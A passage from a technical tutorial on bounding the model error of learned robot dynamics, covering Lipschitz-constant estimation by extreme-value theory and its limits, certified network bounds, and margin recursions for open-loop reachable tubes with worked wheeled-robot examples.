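| Seven-joint arm, no obstacles | 14 | 275 | 0.087 | 0.001 | 0.58 |
| Seven-joint arm, obstacle task | 14 | 1,696 | 0.156 | 0.010 | 0.37 |

All four p-values are far above 0.05, and the allowance never exceeds 7% of the fitted limit.

### What a good fit leaves open

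Knuth and colleagues note that their probability is valid only in the limit of infinitely large batches. For example, suppose 99.99% of pairs have slopes spread uniformly between 0 and 0.2, while the remaining 0.01% come from a steep region and have slopes up to 0.5. If we draw 50 batches of 100 pairs, all 5,000 pairs miss the steep region with probability 0.9999^5000 ≈ 0.61. In that case, the maxima fit a reverse Weibull distribution almost perfectly, with a limit near 0.2 and a small allowance, and the procedure returns less than half the true constant with a stated confidence of 97.5%. The theorem can help only when batches are large enough that nearly all of them contain pairs from the steep region, which here means tens of thousands of pairs per batch.

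The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test cannot detect this problem. It measures the largest gap between the observed distribution of the maxima and the fitted one. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if the fitted distribution were correct, so a high p-value means only that the maxima are consistent with the fit. With few batches, even a poor fit can pass. The standard p-value is also valid only for a distribution chosen in advance, so it comes out too high if the engineer fits the distribution to the same maxima.

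The samples must also be independent. The robot arm samples came from recorded expert motions and random variations around them, and neighbouring states on one recording resemble each other. Using each sample only once, the engineer can form just 137 pairs from the 275 samples. That makes 13 batches of 10 pairs, which is very little data for finding the steepest slope in 14 dimensions.

Growing the trusted domain adds a selection effect. The search for a radius r re-estimates L_e from the same pool of samples in each round and stops when r exceeds ε. A low estimate of L_e makes ε small, so the search is more likely to stop when the estimate is too low. Re-estimating L_e on the final domain with fresh samples would remove this effect.

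Image classifiers offer a way to check how often such estimates fail. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, use extreme-value theory to compute CLEVER, a score that estimates how far an image must change before a network gives it a different label. They divide the gap between the network's outputs for the current label and another label by an estimated Lipschitz constant of that gap, so underestimating the constant makes the score too high. Because they have the network itself, they can compute the gap's steepness at single points, in 500 batches of 1,024, instead of taking slopes between pairs.

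The CLEVER score can be checked with an attack algorithm, which searches for a nearby image that the network labels differently. If the attack finds one, a valid score cannot be larger than the distance to that image. The score was too high on up to 25% of the images for Inception-v3, though usually by a small amount, and on at most 4% for two other large networks. Yet the reverse Weibull fit had passed the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on nearly all images for every network, so many fits that passed the test still gave Lipschitz constants that were provably too low. Knuth and colleagues add an allowance for uncertainty, which the CLEVER score lacks, but their allowance is small.

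Slopes between pairs did much worse. On one network for handwritten digits, the attack succeeded at an average distance of 2.4. CLEVER gave 1.3, but Wood and Zhang's method gave 9.9, so its constants were too low by a factor of roughly four or more. That network has 784 inputs, far more than a robot's state and control, so the error for a robot may be smaller. But an engineer who doesn't know f has to use pairs, because a log does not contain the slope of f at a point.

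Goodfellow (2018) objected in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". The paper's main example is gradient masking, in which a network looks flat at nearly every point but its output can still change over a short distance. Similarly, a staircase is flat everywhere except at its steps, so measuring its slope at random points gives zero.

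*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replies that the score uses the network's outputs before the final squashing function, which avoids one cause of artificial flatness. It adds that many random samples are likely to escape a masked region, but accepts that layers without a usable gradient remain a concern. This answers part of the example but not the general objection, because samples that are only likely to escape still give only an estimate. Slopes between pairs of points avoid the staircase problem, because two points on different steps have different outputs, but they can still miss a steep region.

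### What the confidence level means

For the quadrotor, the final estimate of L_e is 0.216 with 97.5% confidence. The true L_e is a fixed number, so the confidence describes the estimation procedure. Kazemi, Majumdar and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Driven Abstraction-Based Control Synthesis*, explain the confidence as meaning that if someone repeated the whole procedure many times with new samples, the result would be correct in all but a small share of the runs. It does not mean that 97.5% of plans are safe, because if the estimate is too low, every plan that relies on it has the same flaw. In conformal prediction, by contrast, the probability usually concerns a new trajectory.

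Kazemi and colleagues prefer a guarantee that holds everywhere with high confidence to a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee, which allows the result to be wrong on a small part of the space. But their method needs a Lipschitz constant to determine how many samples to collect, and they estimate that constant with extreme-value theory, so their guarantee depends on the same fit.

Jin, Khajenejad and Yong (2020), in *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction*, give a PAC guarantee for the largest slope. To be confident with probability 1 − q that at most a fraction p of pairs exceeds the estimate, they need

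N ≥ (1/p) ln(1/q)

independent samples. For p = 0.001 and q = 0.05 that is 2,996. The formula requires no large-batch limit and no assumption about the shape of the distribution, and it doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. Its weakness is the fraction p. A pair drawn at random will rarely fall in it, but a planner doesn't choose states at random, and the steep region may be where its model is too optimistic.

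A safety guarantee usually needs several constants to be right at once. The feedback planner of Knuth and colleagues uses a learned model of the form g(x, u) = g_0(x) + g_1(x)u, and needs constants for g_0, g_1 and the model error. If each estimate holds with probability 0.975 and they are independent, all three hold with probability 0.975³ ≈ 0.927. Without independence, all three hold with probability at least 1 − 3 × 0.025 = 0.925, by the union bound, since the probability of at least one failure is no more than the sum of the separate failure probabilities. Open-loop execution needs only L_e and L_g, which both hold with probability 0.951 if the estimates are independent and at least 0.950 otherwise.

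Knuth and colleagues set g_0(x) = x for the quadrotor and the arm. This function's Lipschitz constant is exactly 1, so those experiments need only two estimates, and their joint confidence is about 0.95 instead of 0.927.

Raising the confidence level increases the estimate suspiciously little. The quadrotor's allowance of 0.011 implies a standard error of about 0.0056. A confidence of 99.9999% requires 4.75 standard errors, which would raise the estimate from 0.216 to only 0.232. If the main risk is a steep region that the samples missed, this 7% increase cannot reduce the failure rate from one in forty to one in a million, because the formula covers only the uncertainty in fitting a curve to the maxima.

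### Other estimators

A simple alternative, associated with Roman Strongin, is to multiply the largest slope by a safety factor. Chakrabarty and colleagues reject such estimates as provably unreliable. If all the samples fall where the error is constant, the largest slope is zero, and multiplying it by any factor still gives zero.

Rounding up has similar limits. *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) rounds the largest observed slope up to the next value in a preset list, such as 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. The paper proves that the estimate becomes a valid Lipschitz constant within a finite number of uniform samples. If the true constant is 0.3, the estimate is valid once some pair of samples has a slope above 0.2, which rounds up to 0.4. If a fraction Γ of random pairs has such a slope, and t samples are split into t/2 separate pairs, the probability that none of those pairs has one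 is (1 − Γ)^(t/2). This formula applies to a finite number of samples, but Γ depends on the unknown function, so the engineer can't tell when to stop sampling.

Chakrabarty and colleagues use kernel density estimation, which replaces each measured slope with a small smooth bump and adds the bumps into a curve. Their estimate is the largest slope at which the curve is above a small threshold. It can exceed the largest measured slope because the bump around that slope extends past it. A lower threshold gives a higher estimate.

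They tested this on five functions of one variable, running each setting 100 times. With at least 100 samples and a threshold of 0.01 or less, every estimate was above the true constant. For a function with a constant of 8.378, the average estimate was 8.97 from 100 samples and 8.51 from 500. These are good results, but 100 samples cover a line far more densely than a million cover a 12-dimensional box. Their theorem concerns the largest slope before any smoothing, so it doesn't explain the overestimates. If the samples miss a steep region, the smoothed curve ends just above the largest slope in the samples.

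Noise creates the opposite problem, since it can make two nearby samples look infinitely steep. Jin and colleagues handle bounded noise by subtracting it from the difference in outputs and adding it to the distance between inputs:

L̂ = max over pairs of (‖difference in outputs‖ − 2 n_y) / (‖difference in inputs‖ + 2 n_z), or 0 if that is negative,

where n_y and n_z are the largest possible recording errors in the outputs and inputs. Suppose both are 2 mm. Two log entries 1 mm apart whose outputs differ by 4 mm now give a slope of 0 instead of 4. But two entries 100 mm apart whose outputs differ by 5 mm give (5 − 4) / (100 + 4) ≈ 0.01 instead of 0.05. The correction removes false slopes and most of this real one as well, so the estimate is still a lower bound and often a weaker one.

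Keslin (2026), in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*, treats normally distributed noise, which is unbounded. The method averages repeated measurements at each sampled point, then finds the smallest constant for which some function with that Lipschitz constant passes close enough to all the averages. With probability at least 1 − a, where a is a chosen error rate, this estimate does not exceed the true constant.

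Keslin proves that the test will eventually reject any constant below the true one as the number of sampled points grows. Keslin also suggests using a large value of a to make the estimate more likely to exceed the true constant. But this only changes how closely the function must follow the averages, and adds no information about places where nobody took a measurement.

### Why samples alone cannot give an upper bound

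Keslin states that without a sample at every point, the data can give only a lower confidence bound on the Lipschitz constant, not an upper bound. This is because, for any finite set of samples, the true dynamics could have a narrow spike between them with sides steeper than the estimate. The measurements would be the same with or without the spike, so the estimator would return the same number, which would be too low.

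The construction also works against random sampling. The probability that N samples all miss a spike filling a fraction p of the domain is (1 − p)^N, and p can be arbitrarily small. So for any fixed number of samples, there is a function on which the estimator almost certainly fails. Keslin's convergence result is consistent with this because it fixes the function and lets the number of samples grow without limit.

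A confidence of 97.5% depends on an assumption about the function as well as on the data. With extreme-value theory, the assumption is that the observed batch maxima already follow the pattern that leads to the true limit. This assumption may well be reasonable for smooth motion far from contact, but much less so near the edge of a slippery patch.

A robot also needs some assumption of this kind to learn about places it has not visited. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, study robots that collect data only inside a region they already know to be safe. They prove that the largest region that is safe under the current model cannot grow unless data from inside it can improve the model outside it. This requires some form of continuity, for which they use a Lipschitz assumption. Likewise, an estimate of L_e from inside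 the trusted domain is not evidence about the error outside it.

### Constants that can be certified

The learned model g is different because the engineer has its formula. A program can analyse every weight in the network and prove an upper bound on its Lipschitz constant, L_g, without sampling. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) surveys the methods.

| Method | How it works | Result |
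|---|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | Multiplies the greatest stretch of each layer | Upper bound, quick but often very loose |
| Fast-Lip | Finds which neurons can switch on or off within a ball | Upper bound within that ball |
| LipSDP | Solves a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation | Tighter upper bound, much more computation |
| LipMIP | Solves a mixed-integer program over the on–off patterns | Exact constant on a bounded region, impractical for large networks |

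Fast-Lip and LipMIP are for networks of ReLU neurons, which pass positive inputs unchanged and output zero otherwise. LipMIP measures the distance between two points by the largest absolute difference in any coordinate or by the sum of the absolute differences. For a model with a single output, the constant computed with the largest difference is also valid for straight-line distance, but may be too large by a factor of up to √n in n dimensions.

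The product of layer norms is loose because different layers may stretch different directions the most. Suppose the first layer doubles coordinate x and leaves y unchanged, and the second layer triples y and leaves x unchanged. The product of the norms is 2 × 3 = 6, but no direction gets both stretches in full, and the true constant is 3 even with ReLU neurons between the layers. In a deep network this excess can multiply from layer to layer.

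Errors in the published Lipschitz constants of individual neurons also make the bound looser. Luo and colleagues found that earlier work gave the sigmoid, an S-shaped activation function, a constant of 1, although the exact value is ¼. The larger value is still safe, but using it in three layers makes the bound 64 times too large.

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a network is NP-hard, so no known method is both exact and fast on every network. Knuth and colleagues found that LipSDP could not handle their networks, which have up to 4,000 neurons in a single hidden layer, so they estimated the model's constants by sampling too. An engineer who expects to need a certificate can avoid this limit by training a smaller network, or by constraining the weights during training so that the product of layer norms stays small. A certified L_g also raises the joint confidence for open-loop execution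 from 0.95 to 0.975, because only L_e remains uncertain.

The same tools cannot certify L_e, because the model error f − g contains f. They can certify L_g, and L_e ≤ L_f + L_g by the triangle inequality, but the engineer still needs a trustworthy value for L_f from another source.

### What physical knowledge can supply

The part of f that all robots of the same type share often comes from physics. When the current state cancels in f − g, as it does for the quadrotor, the sum rule applies only to the one-step changes.

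For the wheeled robot, rolling without slipping gives a one-step change of

0.1 × (v cos θ, v sin θ, ω)

where v is the speed, θ the heading and ω the turn rate. At speeds up to 1 m/s, a small change in heading, speed or turn rate alters this by at most a tenth as much. The three effects are at right angles to each other, so 0.1 is a Lipschitz constant for the whole expression. If the learned one-step change has a certified constant of 0.12, then L_e is at most 0.22. Assuming only that f and g share a constant of at least 1 gives 2 or more.

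This bound is guaranteed only where the robot rolls without slipping. The slope of 0.5 at the edge of the slippery patch is more than twice the bound, so the engineer would have to exclude the patch from the trusted domain or find a limit on how abruptly grip can change.

Physical limits on speed can bound the error without any Lipschitz constant. A robot that never exceeds 1 m/s moves at most 0.1 m in a step, and if the model also predicts at most 0.1 m of movement, its predicted position is off by at most 0.2 m. This bound holds on any floor, but it uses up the whole margin beside the crate in a single step.

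A limit on curvature is more useful, because it turns measured slopes into an upper bound. Suppose an error has one input and one output and is sampled at points h apart. By the mean value theorem, the error's slope at some point between two neighbouring samples equals the slope of the line joining them. If the error's slope can change by at most M per metre, it never exceeds the largest measured slope plus M h. With a largest measured slope of 0.15, M = 1 and samples 0.05 m apart, L_e is at most 0.20. Denser samples bring the bound closer to the true value, but the engineer still has to know M. The smoothness constant that Sangeerth and colleagues require for their Gaussian process plays the same role as M.

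Logged data can show that the assumed value of L_e is too low, but can't prove that it is high enough. If noise is negligible, one pair of log entries with a slope above that value is enough to refute it. Each new run adds entries to compare with the old ones, so an engineer can keep testing the value after the robot enters service and stop using the margins as soon as a pair's slope exceeds it.

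## How does the error bound give a reachable set under open-loop execution?

Under open-loop execution, the robot applies the same controls that the learned model used to predict the nominal trajectory. The robot's trajectory still separates from the nominal one because the model makes a new error at every step, and because earlier errors make the robot start each step from a different state than the model does. Adding up both effects gives the margin m_k for each step.

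### The basic recursion

With x_k for the true state and z_k for the nominal one, the gap after the next step is

x_{k+1} − z_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k) − g(z_k, u_k).

The error bound doesn't apply to this directly, because f starts from x_k and g from z_k. The way round this is to subtract and add g(x_k, u_k), the model's prediction from the true state:

x_{k+1} − z_{k+1} = [f(x_k, u_k) − g(x_k, u_k)] + [g(x_k, u_k) − g(z_k, u_k)]

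The first bracket is the model error at the true state, which is at most ε if (x_k, u_k) lies in the trusted domain D. The second compares two predictions by the same model under the same control, from states at most m_k apart, so it is at most L_g m_k. By the triangle inequality, the gap at step k + 1 is at most

m_{k+1} = ε + L_g m_k.

The starting value m_0 is the largest possible distance between the robot's actual starting state and the one used for planning. If the starting state is known exactly, m_0 is zero and m_1 is ε.

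Suppose the wheeled robot's model predicts rolling without slipping, in steps of 0.1 seconds. Two predictions that start with headings φ radians apart differ in their movement by at most 0.1vφ, where v is the speed. The starting difference also carries over in full, so L_g is at most 1 + 0.1v, which is 1.1 at 1 m/s and 1 when the robot turns on the spot. Earlier errors therefore need not shrink. The next section covers how quickly the margin grows as a result.

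The Lipschitz constant L_g only has to hold for the control u_k and for states within m_k of z_k, so the planner can use a different value at each step. For models of the form g_0(x) + g_1(x)u, which Knuth and colleagues use, L_g is at most the constant of g_0 plus ‖u_k‖ times the constant of g_1, so m_k grows more slowly when ‖u_k‖ is small.

This recursion predates its use with neural networks. Raimondo, Limon and colleagues, in *Robust Model Predictive Control Algorithms for Nonlinear Systems*, credit the bound to a 2002 paper by Limon and others. They treat the model error as a bounded disturbance and shrink the set of allowed states by a ball that grows with each predicted step. *SAD-Flower* (2025), on generating robot plans, and *ATLAS* (2026), on planning with models that predict encoded observations, derive the same kind of bound for a learned model.

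### A recursion that depends on the path

The basic recursion adds the worst error in D at every step, even where the model is accurate. A tighter version starts from the error bound at the nominal point. The bound at (x, u) is E(x, u), the minimum over all data points of L_e × (distance from (x, u) to the data point) + (error recorded there).

The planner can't evaluate E at the true state, which it doesn't know. But the error can change by at most L_e m_k between the nominal state and the true one, so

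‖e(x_k, u_k)‖ ≤ E(z_k, u_k) + L_e m_k.

Putting this in place of ε gives the second recursion:

m_{k+1} = E(z_k, u_k) + (L_g + L_e) m_k

Chou and colleagues split the error the same way in continuous time for a robot with feedback. They explain that the extra L_e term arises because a robot that strays farther visits more states and may meet larger model errors. Pin, Magni and colleagues, in *Robust Receding-Horizon Control of Nonlinear Systems with State Dependent Uncertainties*, find the same sum of two Lipschitz constants for open-loop predictions. In their setting, model error grows with distance from the origin instead of from data, so their margins depend on where the plan starts.

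With feedback, the error's Lipschitz constant reduces the rate at which the controller shrinks the tube, as in *Dynamic Constraint Tightening for Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Racing via Contraction Analysis* (2026).

The second recursion gives the smaller margin when E(z_k, u_k) + L_e m_k is less than ε, or equivalently when

m_k < (ε − E(z_k, u_k)) / L_e.

With ε = 0.02, E = 0.007 and L_e = 0.1, that holds for any margin below 0.13. Both bounds are valid at every step, so the planner can simply take the smaller one each time:

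m_{k+1} = L_g m_k + min{ ε, E(z_k, u_k) + L_e m_k }

If L_g is fixed, the basic recursion's margins depend only on the step number, so an engineer can compute them once and inflate the obstacles before planning starts. The second recursion gives each candidate path its own margins, so the planner has to compute them as it searches.

In return, the planner can distinguish routes where the model is well supported by data from routes where it is not. Suppose L_g = 1.1, L_e = 0.1, m_0 = 0.01, and D consists of balls of radius 0.1 around the data points. One route stays 0.02 from data points where the model was off by 0.002, so E is 0.004 throughout and the margin after four steps is 0.042. Another route stays 0.08 from data points where the model was off by 0.008, so E is 0.016 and the margin is 0.028 after one step. A ball of that radius around the route reaches 0.108 from the data point, so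 it no longer fits inside the data ball. The basic recursion would give both routes the same margins.

There is a third way to split the gap. Adding and subtracting f(z_k, u_k), instead of g(x_k, u_k), gives

m_{k+1} = E(z_k, u_k) + L_f m_k,

where L_f is a Lipschitz constant of the true dynamics with respect to the state. Since f is the sum of the model and its error, the smallest valid L_f never exceeds L_g + L_e. For a wheeled robot that really does roll without slipping, L_f is at most 1.1, compared with 1.2 for the sum above. This version is only available to an engineer who can get L_f from physics. *Dynamics of Protected State Evolution* (2026), which proves a general theorem about tubes, also works with the constant of the true update, and lets it vary from step to step.

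### Why the balls contain the true states

At every step k of the plan, ‖x_k − z_k‖ ≤ m_k, provided that the constants ε, L_g and L_e are valid on D and that, at each earlier step j, every state in the ball B_{m_j}(z_j), paired with the control u_j, lies in D. The proof is by induction.

*Start.* The true starting state is within m_0 of z_0, because that is how the engineer chose m_0.

For the induction step, suppose ‖x_k − z_k‖ ≤ m_k. Then x_k is in the ball around z_k. Every state in that ball, paired with u_k, lies in D, so (x_k, u_k) does too. The model error at (x_k, u_k) is therefore at most ε. The model's predictions from x_k and z_k under u_k differ by at most L_g m_k, so ‖x_{k+1} − z_{k+1}‖ ≤ ε + L_g m_k = m_{k+1}.

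The second recursion is the same except that E(z_k, u_k) + L_e m_k replaces ε. In both cases, the balls form a tube around the nominal trajectory.

The proof uses the error bound at the true state, so checking that the nominal trajectory stays inside D is not enough. Suppose the nominal path passes 0.05 m from the edge of the slippery patch, which the engineer has excluded from D, and the margin has reached 0.08 m. The nominal pair is in D, but the robot may already be on the patch, where the error can be far larger than ε. The next margin and every later one may then be too small.

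Some published versions of the bound assume this condition. *ATLAS* assumes that the Lipschitz constant holds on all the true and predicted states it compares. In *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) begin with a lemma that assumes both trajectories stay inside the allowed set. These results are correct, but a planner that uses the bound to locate the true trajectory can't assume in advance where that trajectory lies. Yu and colleagues remove the assumption in a later theorem by shrinking the allowed set for the nominal state at each predicted step, so that the ball around that state always fits inside the original set. *Dynamics of Protected State Evolution* includes the condition in its theorem, which requires each ball to lie in the domain of the update before the step bound is applied.

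Knuth and colleagues also prove containment by induction in their 2020 paper, but only for closed-loop execution. Their tube has a fixed radius ε because a feedback law cancels the accumulated error at each step. Without feedback, the true state is guaranteed to stay within ε of the plan for the first step only, and only if the initial state is known exactly. From the second step on, the guarantee requires the recursions above. In their two-dimensional test without feedback, the system drifted to the edge of the trusted domain, then left it and diverged.

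### Checking the domain during the rollout

Testing every state in a ball would be impossible, but one distance is enough when D is a union of balls of radius r around data points. The ball around z_k, paired with u_k, lies in D if some data point satisfies

‖(z_k, u_k) − (x_i, u_i)‖ ≤ r − m_k.

This is the r − ε test of Knuth and colleagues with the growing margin m_k in place of ε. Chou and colleagues use the same test but add an allowance for the feedback correction, which moves the control away from its planned value. This allowance is zero in open loop.

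A larger margin makes the test stricter, and no plan can pass it once the margin m_k exceeds the data-ball radius r, however far away the nearest obstacle is.

The test can also reject a ball that lies in D, because two data balls may cover it together when neither does alone. For example, suppose a system has one state coordinate and no control, with data points at 0 and 0.1 and r = 0.06. The trusted domain is the interval from −0.06 to 0.16. A nominal state of 0.05 with a margin of 0.05 gives the ball from 0 to 0.1, which lies inside that domain. The test rejects it because the nearest data point is 0.05 away and the test allows at most 0.01.

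With this check, an engineer can also obtain L_g and L_e from slope limits, even though D is usually not convex. The line from z_k to x_k stays inside the ball around z_k, which the check has shown is in D. For E, the planner can restrict the minimum to data points within r of the nominal pair, because the line from the pair to each such point stays inside that point's ball.

Passing the check helps to settle which recursion is smaller. If the nominal pair passes with data point i, then

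E(z_k, u_k) + L_e m_k ≤ L_e (r − m_k) + ‖e(x_i, u_i)‖ + L_e m_k = L_e r + ‖e(x_i, u_i)‖.

The training error at that point is at most e_T, the largest in D. When D consists of complete balls and the engineer counts only their centres as data, points on the edge of D are exactly r from the nearest centre, so the dispersion is r. Then ε = L_e r + e_T, and the second recursion never gives the larger margin. The basic recursion can give the smaller margin if ε is less than L_e r + e_T, for example because speed limits cut off parts of the balls or because ε is derived from physics.

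### The procedure, and four steps by hand

Given a starting estimate z_0, its uncertainty m_0 and controls u_0 to u_{K−1}, the planner first checks that the ball around z_0 is clear of obstacles. Then, starting from k = 0:

1. Look for a data point within r − m_k of (z_k, u_k). If there is none, stop and reject the plan.
2. Roll the model forward: z_{k+1} = g(z_k, u_k).
3. Update the margin with either recursion, or with the smaller of the two.
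4. If the ball of radius m_{k+1} around z_{k+1} touches an obstacle, stop and reject the plan.
5. If k + 1 = K, accept the plan provided the last ball fits inside the goal. Otherwise increase k by one and return to the first item.

The domain check comes before the margin update because the update is valid only if the check passes. The last state needs no domain check because no control is applied from it.

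Suppose the wheeled robot drives down the middle of the gap beside the crate, with 0.2 m of room on each side of the nominal path after subtracting the robot's radius. Take L_g = 1.1, L_e = 0.1 and r = 0.1. The dispersion is also 0.1 and the largest training error is 0.01, so ε = 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.02. The starting state is uncertain by 0.01. The basic recursion gives the following results.

| Step k | Margin m_k | Distance allowed, r − m_k | Nearest data point | Domain check | Next margin |
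|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.03 | pass | 0.02 + 1.1 × 0.010 = 0.031 |
| 1 | 0.031 | 0.069 | 0.04 | pass | 0.02 + 1.1 × 0.031 = 0.054 |
| 2 | 0.054 | 0.046 | 0.03 | pass | 0.02 + 1.1 × 0.054 = 0.080 |
| 3 | 0.080 | 0.020 | 0.04 | fail | none |

The check fails at step 3 because the margin has grown. The nominal pair itself is well inside D and only 0.04 from its nearest data point, no farther than at step 1, where the check passed. A program that tested only the nominal pair would compute a fourth margin of 0.107, well below the 0.2 m of room, and accept the plan without a guarantee.

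If the model is off by 0.003 at each of the nearest data points, the values of E in the second recursion are 0.006, 0.007, 0.006 and 0.007.

| Step k | Margin m_k | Distance allowed, r − m_k | Nearest data point | Domain check | Next margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.03 | pass | 0.006 + 1.2 × 0.010 = 0.018 |
| 1 | 0.018 | 0.082 | 0.04 | pass | 0.007 + 1.2 × 0.018 = 0.029 |
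| 2 | 0.029 | 0.071 | 0.03 | pass | 0.006 + 1.2 × 0.029 = 0.040 |
| 3 | 0.040 | 0.060 | 0.04 | pass | 0.007 + 1.2 × 0.040 = 0.055 |

The same plan now passes all four steps with a margin of about 0.055, because this version uses the error near the path instead of the worst error in D.

If a check fails, the margins up to that step are still valid. The planner can try another control at that step, since the distance to the data depends on the control too, or it can go back and choose a path with a smaller margin. It can't end the plan there and have the robot brake without a check, because braking is also a control and has to pass the same one.

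Planners that grow a tree of possible paths run these checks on each new branch. Chou and colleagues store the error bound with every state in the tree and start each extension from the stored value. After a branch passes through a region of high model error, its tube is wide, so the planner may have to reject an extension that it could have accepted from a branch with a narrower tube.

The domain check applies to state-control pairs, but the planner has not yet chosen a control for a newly added state. Knuth and colleagues therefore accept the state if at least one control would put the pair safely inside D, then test the actual pair once the planner has chosen a control.

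### What the set covers

Each run of the procedure covers one sequence of controls. To compare several candidate plans, the planner can run the procedure on each one. It can also use values of ε and L_g that hold for all the plans, as *ATLAS* does, to get one margin that is valid for every plan.

Yu and colleagues show how to cover a continuous range of controls. In their case, a neural network imitates a slower controller and its outputs are slightly off. If each applied control is within δ of the planned one, and the model's prediction changes by at most L_u per unit of control, the recursion becomes

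m_{k+1} = ε + L_g m_k + L_u δ.

For the wheeled robot, L_u is 0.1, so motors that miss the commanded speed by up to 0.05 m/s add 0.005 m per step. The domain check must then use r − m_k − δ, because the applied control may be farther from the data than the planned one.

The recursion requires the robot and the model to receive the same controls, but those controls need not be fixed in advance. *Model Predictive Control with High-Probability Safety Guarantee for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2025) illustrates this with a linear system whose controls depend on the measured state. Subtracting one trajectory from the other cancels the control term, so the gap evolves as if there were no feedback. However, if the controls are chosen during the run, the nominal trajectory isn't the one the planner checked for obstacles beforehand.

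The tube covers every starting state within m_0 of z_0. This ball is larger than necessary if the possible starting states form a long, thin set. For example, if the robot may start anywhere along a 0.2 m line but its sideways position is exact, m_0 must be 0.1 m, and the recursion carries that 0.1 m forward in every direction.

In *Neural Network-assisted Interval Reachability for Systems with Control Barrier Function-Based Safe Controllers*, Ajeyemi, Jafarpour and Dall'Anese (2025) handle uncertainty about the starting state separately from approximation error. They first compute boxes that contain every trajectory of the approximate system from a box of starting states. To each box they then add a ball that accounts only for the approximation error and has radius zero at the start. In one simulation, computing the boxes for 12 sets of starting states took about 2.15 seconds, and adding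 the balls took about 0.02 seconds. This approach also works with a learned dynamics model if every nominal trajectory from the starting set passes the domain check.

Their approximation error comes from using a network to approximate a controller, and they assume a bound on it over a region containing both trajectories. In that simulation the bound was 0.19, the same as the largest error they report from training on a grid of about 99,000 points. This bound doesn't account for the distance between grid points, as the term L_e b does in ε.

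The recursion bounds the robot's position at steps k and k + 1, but not during the tenth of a second between them. The robot can therefore clip a corner of the crate between steps even if both balls are clear of it. If the robot's speed is limited to 1 m/s, it travels at most 0.1 m per step, so it is always within 0.05 m of its position at either the previous step or the next one. Adding 0.05 m to every margin in the obstacle check therefore covers the whole step, but uses a quarter of the 0.2 m of room on each side. Halving the time step would halve this allowance, but the model would need refitting and the plan would take twice as many steps.

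Ajeyemi and colleagues avoid the problem by working in continuous time. They bound the growth rate of the gap between the two trajectories by a multiple of the current gap plus a constant for the approximation error. Integrating this bound gives a radius that is valid at every instant. A model that predicts only the next sampled state provides no such rate to integrate, so a robot using one needs the speed limit or some other limit on its motion within a step.

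## How fast does the required margin grow with time?

Applying the recursion m_{k+1} = ε + L_g m_k repeatedly gives the margin at any later step:

m_1 = L_g m_0 + ε

m_2 = L_g² m_0 + ε(1 + L_g)

m_3 = L_g³ m_0 + ε(1 + L_g + L_g²)

The bracket is a geometric series, so

m_k = L_g^k m_0 + ε (L_g^k − 1)/(L_g − 1) if L_g ≠ 1,

m_k = m_0 + kε if L_g = 1.

*SJEPA* (2026), on models that predict encoded observations, gives the same formula and notes that a small one-step error ε does not ensure that the Lipschitz constant L_g is below 1, so both need checking. Over long plans, L_g matters far more than ε.

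### Shrinking, steady and growing gaps

The table gives the margin for ε = 0.01 when the starting state is known exactly.

| L_g | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1.01 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.64 | 1.70 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 0.57 | 11.6 | 1,378 |

With L_g = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, each step removes at least a tenth of the existing gap and adds at most 0.01. These balance when the gap is 0.1, so the required margin levels off at ε/(1 − L_g) = 0.1, however long the plan is. The contribution from uncertainty about the starting state shrinks toward zero.

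With L_g = 1, the existing gap carries over unchanged and each step's error is added to it. Even this growth is demanding, because Knuth and colleagues' bound of 0.134 for the simulated quadrotor would add up to 0.54 after four open-loop steps. If the bound is read as an angle in radians, the total would exceed the 9° of tilt in the training data on the second step.

With L_g above 1, the growth is exponential. Rearranging the formula shows how model error compares with uncertainty about the start:

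m_k = L_g^k (m_0 + ε/(L_g − 1)) − ε/(L_g − 1)

A one-step error of 0.01 with L_g = 1.1 therefore makes the margin grow as fast as a starting uncertainty of 0.1 would. The earliest errors contribute most to the margin because every later step magnifies them. Errors from the first ten steps make up 62% of the 50-step margin, so accuracy matters more near the start of the plan than near its end.

*MotionCore* (2026), a paper on simulating moving objects in video, concludes from a similar formula that such a bound is informative only if the model expands distances very little or not at all. This is consistent with the table, where the margin after 50 steps is manageable at L_g = 1.01 but too large to be useful at 1.1.

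### The longest safe horizon

Let d be the clearance, meaning the largest margin the plan can tolerate before a ball touches an obstacle. Setting m_k ≤ d and solving for k gives, for L_g > 1 and m_0 = 0,

k ≤ ln(1 + d(L_g − 1)/ε) / ln L_g.

For a clearance of 0.5, L_g = 1.1 and ε = 0.01, the limit is ln 6 / ln 1.1 ≈ 18.8, so the plan is safe for 18 steps. Halving the model error ε to 0.005 extends this only to 25 steps.

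| ε | Safe steps, L_g = 1.1 | Safe steps, L_g = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 18 | 50 |
| 0.005 | 25 | 100 |
| 0.0025 | 31 | 200 |
| 0.00125 | 38 | 400 |

Halving ε halves the margin at every step. But at 10% growth per step, a margin doubles in about seven steps, so halving ε extends the horizon by only about seven steps for the same margin. In general, each halving adds ln 2 / ln L_g steps, so the horizon grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε.

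For the wheeled robot's five inputs, halving the part of ε that comes from distance adds about 0.7 seconds, or seven steps, of planning time but requires at least 32 times as much driving. For the quadrotor's 12 inputs, adding the same seven steps requires at least 4,096 times as much data.

Uncertainty about the starting position limits the horizon no matter how much data the model is trained on. If that uncertainty is 0.01 and L_g = 1.1, the required margin reaches the clearance of 0.5 after 41 steps, even with a perfect model.

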